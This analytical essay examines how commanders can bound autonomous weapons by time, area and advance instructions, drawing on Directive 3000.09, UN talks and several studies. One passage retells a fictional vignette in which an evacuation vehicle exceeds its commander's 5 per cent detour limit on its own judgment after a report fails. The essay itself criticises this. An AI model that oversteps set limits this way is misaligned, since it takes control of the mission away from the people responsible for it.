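An officer who may lose contact with his drones can try to program the whole purpose of an order into them beforehand. He can also limit where and for how long they fight, so that less goes wrong if part of the purpose is missing. US policy, set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, relies mainly on such limits. The directive also contains the US definition of an autonomous weapon.

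### Ended or referred back

The 2023 version of the directive requires testing and training that give "sufficient confidence" in how a weapon will behave. The weapon must complete its engagements within a period, an area and any other relevant limits, consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. In outline:

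```
IF clock > end_time OR outside_area OR other_limit_broken
THEN end_engagement OR ask_operator
```

When the enemy jams the radio, only the first option is left.

The original 2012 directive set limits only on time. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, writes that the new clause stops the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, also notes that testing previously had to "ensure" good behaviour but now has to provide only sufficient confidence in it. The softer wording is more accurate, since no test programme could ensure good behaviour.

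The clause sets no numerical limits on time or area, so a month over 10,000 square kilometres might qualify if that is what the commander intended. Someone also has to decide whether the area limits where the weapon can go, where its targets can be or how far its explosions can reach. The directive excludes mines, although some fit its definition of an autonomous weapon and can remain active in the ground for years.

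Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Such a review would have been worthwhile for Patriot, whose engineers adapted its automatic mode from a defence against nuclear missiles. But the directive exempts weapons that defend bases and ships against objects such as missiles while an operator supervises, so Patriot might not have needed approval.

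*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, lists changes to the directive in 2017 and 2023 and treats the 2023 text as current policy. Deveraux takes the clause to mean that a weapon that cannot reach its operator must destroy itself or return to base. But the clause requires only that the engagement end, so a drone could presumably also hold fire and keep watching.

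### Intentions or control

For about a decade, governments in the UN talks on conventional weapons have argued over how much human involvement an autonomous weapon needs. In March 2019 the American delegate said the aim should be that "machines help effectuate the intention of commanders and the operators of weapon systems". The United States objected that the rival demand, for "meaningful human control", was too ambiguous to be useful.

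Supporters of that demand have never agreed on a definition. Hepworth and colleagues report four features that existing definitions share:

- operators have the training and information to make sound decisions
- they can intervene, and have enough time to do so
- testing has shown that the weapon is predictable and reliable
- somebody is accountable at every stage of the weapon's life

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants effective supervision and timely deactivation, and also a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people.

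The American directive has similar provisions for most of this, including procedures for switching a weapon off. The two sides differ mainly in that the directive does not require a person to be able to stop each attack. Captain Rogers had full control of his missiles on the *Vincennes* and still shot down an airliner he would never have chosen to attack, which supports the American view that control does not guarantee the intended result. But most of a commander's intention is unwritten, so nobody can fully check in advance that a weapon will carry it out. A person who can step in is one safeguard against whatever the programmers missed. Removing that person is easier to justify if the weapon can act only briefly and in a small area.

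The talks have moved slowly. In 2019 the expert group agreed on guiding principles, one of which is that accountability cannot pass to machines. Its 2023 report recommended limits on a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale, much like those in the directive. Russia objected in 2024 to discussing meaningful human control at all. By 2025 the group was using the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with the one their opponents prefer, "control". Deveraux still found no consensus in January 2026 on what has to happen before anyone activates such a weapon. In September 2026 the states agreed on the elements of a definition, which helps to settle which weapons they are discussing but not how much control people must keep over them.

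### A tank hunter on an empty road

In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, tries to reconcile the two positions by keeping the phrase "meaningful human control" but defining it as whatever control a commander needs to command responsibly. Commanders don't control each soldier's trigger, but the law holds them liable for their soldiers' crimes if they knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. An autonomous weapon would therefore have to let its commander understand what it can and can't do, limit at least the time and place of its operation, and investigate when it does something unexpected.

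Miller's example is a weapon that hunts tanks and misidentifies civilian vehicles slightly more often than a person would. The commander could restrict it to stretches of road far from towns, at hours with little traffic, and put up roadblocks. The benefit is easy to calculate with invented figures. Suppose the weapon mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank and operates for six hours:

```
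wrong attacks = error rate x civilian vehicles per hour x hours

near a town, by day:     0.001 x 300 x 6 = 1.8
open road, at night:     0.001 x   5 x 6 = 0.03
```

The limits cut the expected number of wrong attacks by a factor of 60 without improving the software, so a lorry driver who does come down the road at night is in as much danger as before.

Closer to a town, the commander could add areas where the weapon may not fire, or require a person to supervise it. Miller also wants commanders to be able to decide beforehand what a supervised weapon does if jamming cuts it off from its supervisor. If the mission would be lawful without supervision, the weapon may continue, and otherwise it must stop attacking.

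The requirement to investigate is meant to close a gap in accountability. If a weapon does something nobody could have foreseen, its commander has probably committed no crime. Miller argues that this can happen only once, because afterwards the commander knows about the problem. This argument holds for a fault that recurs, but the two fatal Patriot shootdowns in 2003 had different causes, so investigating the first would not have revealed the fault behind the second. Miller accepts that investigators also need software whose decisions they can explain, and that without it commanders may have to restrict the weapon severely or give it up.

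Deveraux focuses more on what a staff should do before launch. The monograph proposes rules for who is certified to use the weapons, who can release them, how their use is restricted, and who is accountable for mistakes. To set the restrictions, planners would complete a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets in each phase of the operation, and how long the weapon may go without human contact. A division or task force would have authority over weapons sent deep into enemy territory, while brigades or battalions would control less contentious ones.

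The checklist would make the directive much more usable. By Deveraux's count, the directive uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times. The monograph's larger claim is that people always control these weapons because they design them and choose when to use them. This claim is less helpful because it makes human control true by definition, even for a weapon that nobody can recall.

Deveraux also prefers a list of forbidden targets to a list of permitted ones, because it leaves commanders more freedom. However, the weapon could then attack anything the planners forgot to forbid. A list of permitted targets is safer, but the weapon must still recognize them correctly. Deveraux suggests tracked vehicles as an easily distinguished military target, but crawler tractors also have tracks, so the weapon could mistake one carrying a family for a military vehicle.

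### Instructions for when nobody can answer

*Meaningful Human Command: Advance Control Directives* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an advance control directive, which would record a commander's decisions before a machine goes where nobody can intervene. The idea comes from medicine, where patients have written advance care directives since the 1970s to state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

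A team of lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced officers would help the commander prepare it. They would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down events that happen too fast for people to follow and speeding up long, dull patrols. The commander who signs the directive would need an intimate knowledge of the machine, while senior commanders would need a good summary and would accept ultimate responsibility. Devitt suggests nine kinds of content, not all of which a machine could use:

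| Contents | What the machine could do with them |
|---|---|
| description of the machine, such as its range and sensors | compare it with its own readings |
| terrain, weather and other conditions of use | check those it can measure |
| authorised missions and their limits | test limits given as numbers |
| legal obligations | nothing, until someone turns them into rules |
| the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk | apply proxies that someone has chosen |
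| who is responsible for which functions | nothing, since this is for people |
| safety procedures | follow them |
| retrieval of a damaged machine | follow the steps |
| records for later review | keep them |

The directive governs the machine for a specified period without contact, and the machine provides its records when contact resumes. The directive's authority presumably lapses at the end of that period. The nine items do not include an expiry time or an instruction for what the machine should do if the period ends before contact resumes, and both would be worth adding.

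Devitt acknowledges a great deal of evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, although they have helped some patients with dementia and some elderly New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic. They often fail because illnesses change quickly and patients struggle to imagine the choices they will face. Devitt answers that a machine can have a narrower range of functions than a patient has illnesses, and that it will not change its mind. This is persuasive for a torpedo sent to disable one ship, but less so for a vessel on a long patrol. Devitt imagines such a vessel coming near a stranded boat with Australian citizens aboard, where helping would give away its position. If nobody foresaw this, the vessel will carry on, and the commander may have to answer for its failure to help them.

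An advance care directive can be vague and still be useful because a relative or doctor can work out what the patient would have wanted. Software has to apply an advance control directive as written, so Devitt expects the directive to spell out many more options than an order to soldiers would. But detailed plans have their own dangers. One of Devitt's examples is the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

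The comparison works best for refusals. A patient can refuse a ventilator without foreseeing exactly how the illness will develop, and a commander can forbid a weapon to fire after noon without knowing what it will have encountered by then. Instructions to act depend much more on foreseeing the circumstances. Forbidding fire can also cause harm, though, if the weapon is protecting people from incoming missiles.

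Devitt also borrows a useful standard from medicine, that consent counts only if the person giving it had the relevant facts. By that standard, an officer could not have validly signed for Patriot in 2003 without knowing that it had mistaken aircraft for anti-radiation missiles in tests. The comparison is weaker on whose consent is at stake, because patients decide about their own bodies, while the officer's decision also affects people living near a target, who have not consented.

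### A detour of seven per cent

In April 2026, Hepworth and colleagues extended the phrase "meaningful human command" by applying mission command to machines. They argue that constant supervision gives an enemy a radio link to attack and wastes the machine's speed, so a commander should instead let the machine choose its own methods within certified limits. Their example is a fictional, unarmed ground vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier when enemy missiles make a helicopter flight too dangerous.

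The vehicle offers the commander three routes. He picks one partly hidden by trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, it must "notify me with a recommendation". The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 or 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves it.

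The paper treats 5 per cent as a limit that the vehicle exceeded for the sake of the larger purpose. The order as worded only requires it to notify the commander. It leaves open whether an undelivered message counts, whether the vehicle must wait for a reply, and whether the delay from driving slowly counts towards the total. An encoding of the order would need at least one more line:

```
goal:    casualty reaches surgery alive
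prefer:  concealment over speed
report:  IF detour_delay > 5% THEN notify(commander)
missing: IF notify fails THEN ...
```

In the story, the vehicle fills in the last line by itself. Under Miller's proposal, the commander would have filled it in before departure.

Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed vehicles, but it would require a weapon that had reached a limit on its attack to stop. Deveraux states that such a weapon may not continue "under a broader intent". An ambulance can reasonably be allowed to continue, because stopping may kill the patient, but it is also reasonable to make a weapon stop, since this usually endangers nobody new.

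Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise the ratings of how far machines can meet the principles of mission command. They raise commander's intent, orders and initiative from "yes and no" to "yes", though initiative only within bounds, and leave mutual trust at "no". A vignette can't support the higher ratings. It can show that an idea is coherent and expose a missing instruction, as this one does, but the authors decided that the detour was safe and that the commander would approve, so the outcome is no evidence of how often a real machine would choose well. If the commander had set the 5 per cent limit because his engineers were about to mine the only other track, the vehicle would have reasoned in the same way and driven the casualty into the mines.

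The authors recognise that a real mission would need more than a philosophical fit, because someone would have to encode the vehicle's basic actions, the larger activities built from them, the constraints and the commander's intent. They suggest using Onto4MAT, an ontology that some of them helped develop, to represent decisions, roles, effects, constraints and justifications. With the intent in that form, a machine could divide its mission and delegate parts to other machines. Hepworth and colleagues concede that nobody has yet defined or measured a machine's side of the "shared understanding" that such delegation relies on. A language model could write the encoding from a spoken order, but somebody would still have to check that it had picked the right goal.

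### The Swedish test

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snowy test range in Sweden, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. BAE Systems built the drone, and the Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied the AI. The test became widely known only in September. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), people set the mission's parameters and pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by but never took over. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human.

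Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, describes the drone as having no outside communications, while InternetUA reports a continuous connection. Both could be right if the link was for the standby pilot and the AI didn't use it. The test would then be a fair demonstration that a small onboard computer can find, rank and attack a target, but a poor test of what the drone does when it loses contact. According to Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), modern defence systems increasingly have to handle missions without an operator or a network. On such a mission, the drone could not refer anything back to an operator.

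One successful strike is also very little evidence of reliability. At 95 per cent confidence, it rules out only success rates below 5 per cent.

The map simplifies the logic. Limits on time and area form a flat list, and breaking any one of them stops the attack, so an officer can check each limit separately. Nested exceptions return only if somebody adds them, for example by letting the drone pursue a target outside the area unless the target is heading for a town.

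A time limit and a set of coordinates are much easier to ground in the world than a label such as "enemy vehicle", although jamming can mislead a navigation system and a planner can leave the minus sign off a coordinate. Inside the boundary, the software still has to recognise its target, unless the whole area is a military objective. In 2018 the United States gave the UN group the example of an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex, and compared this to artillery fire on the same area. Even there, the weapon might meet soldiers who were trying to surrender.

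A boundary's usefulness also depends on the judgment of the person who draws it. In July 2026 a Russian drone trying to reach a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe that Russia lets AI choose such drones' final targets, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). A boundary would not have protected the people near the petrol station if the station had been inside the area where attacks were allowed.

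Limits on time and area help least with context. A short mission leaves less time for the commander's information to go out of date, but the limits don't include the reason for the attack. The Swedish drone's ranking did include a small part of it, because a person or some training data had ranked an engineering vehicle above the other objects. Such vehicles can clear mines or lay bridges, so the ranking might suit a commander who wants to stop an enemy advance, but not one who has let the vehicle through because it is clearing a minefield that his own brigade needs to cross.
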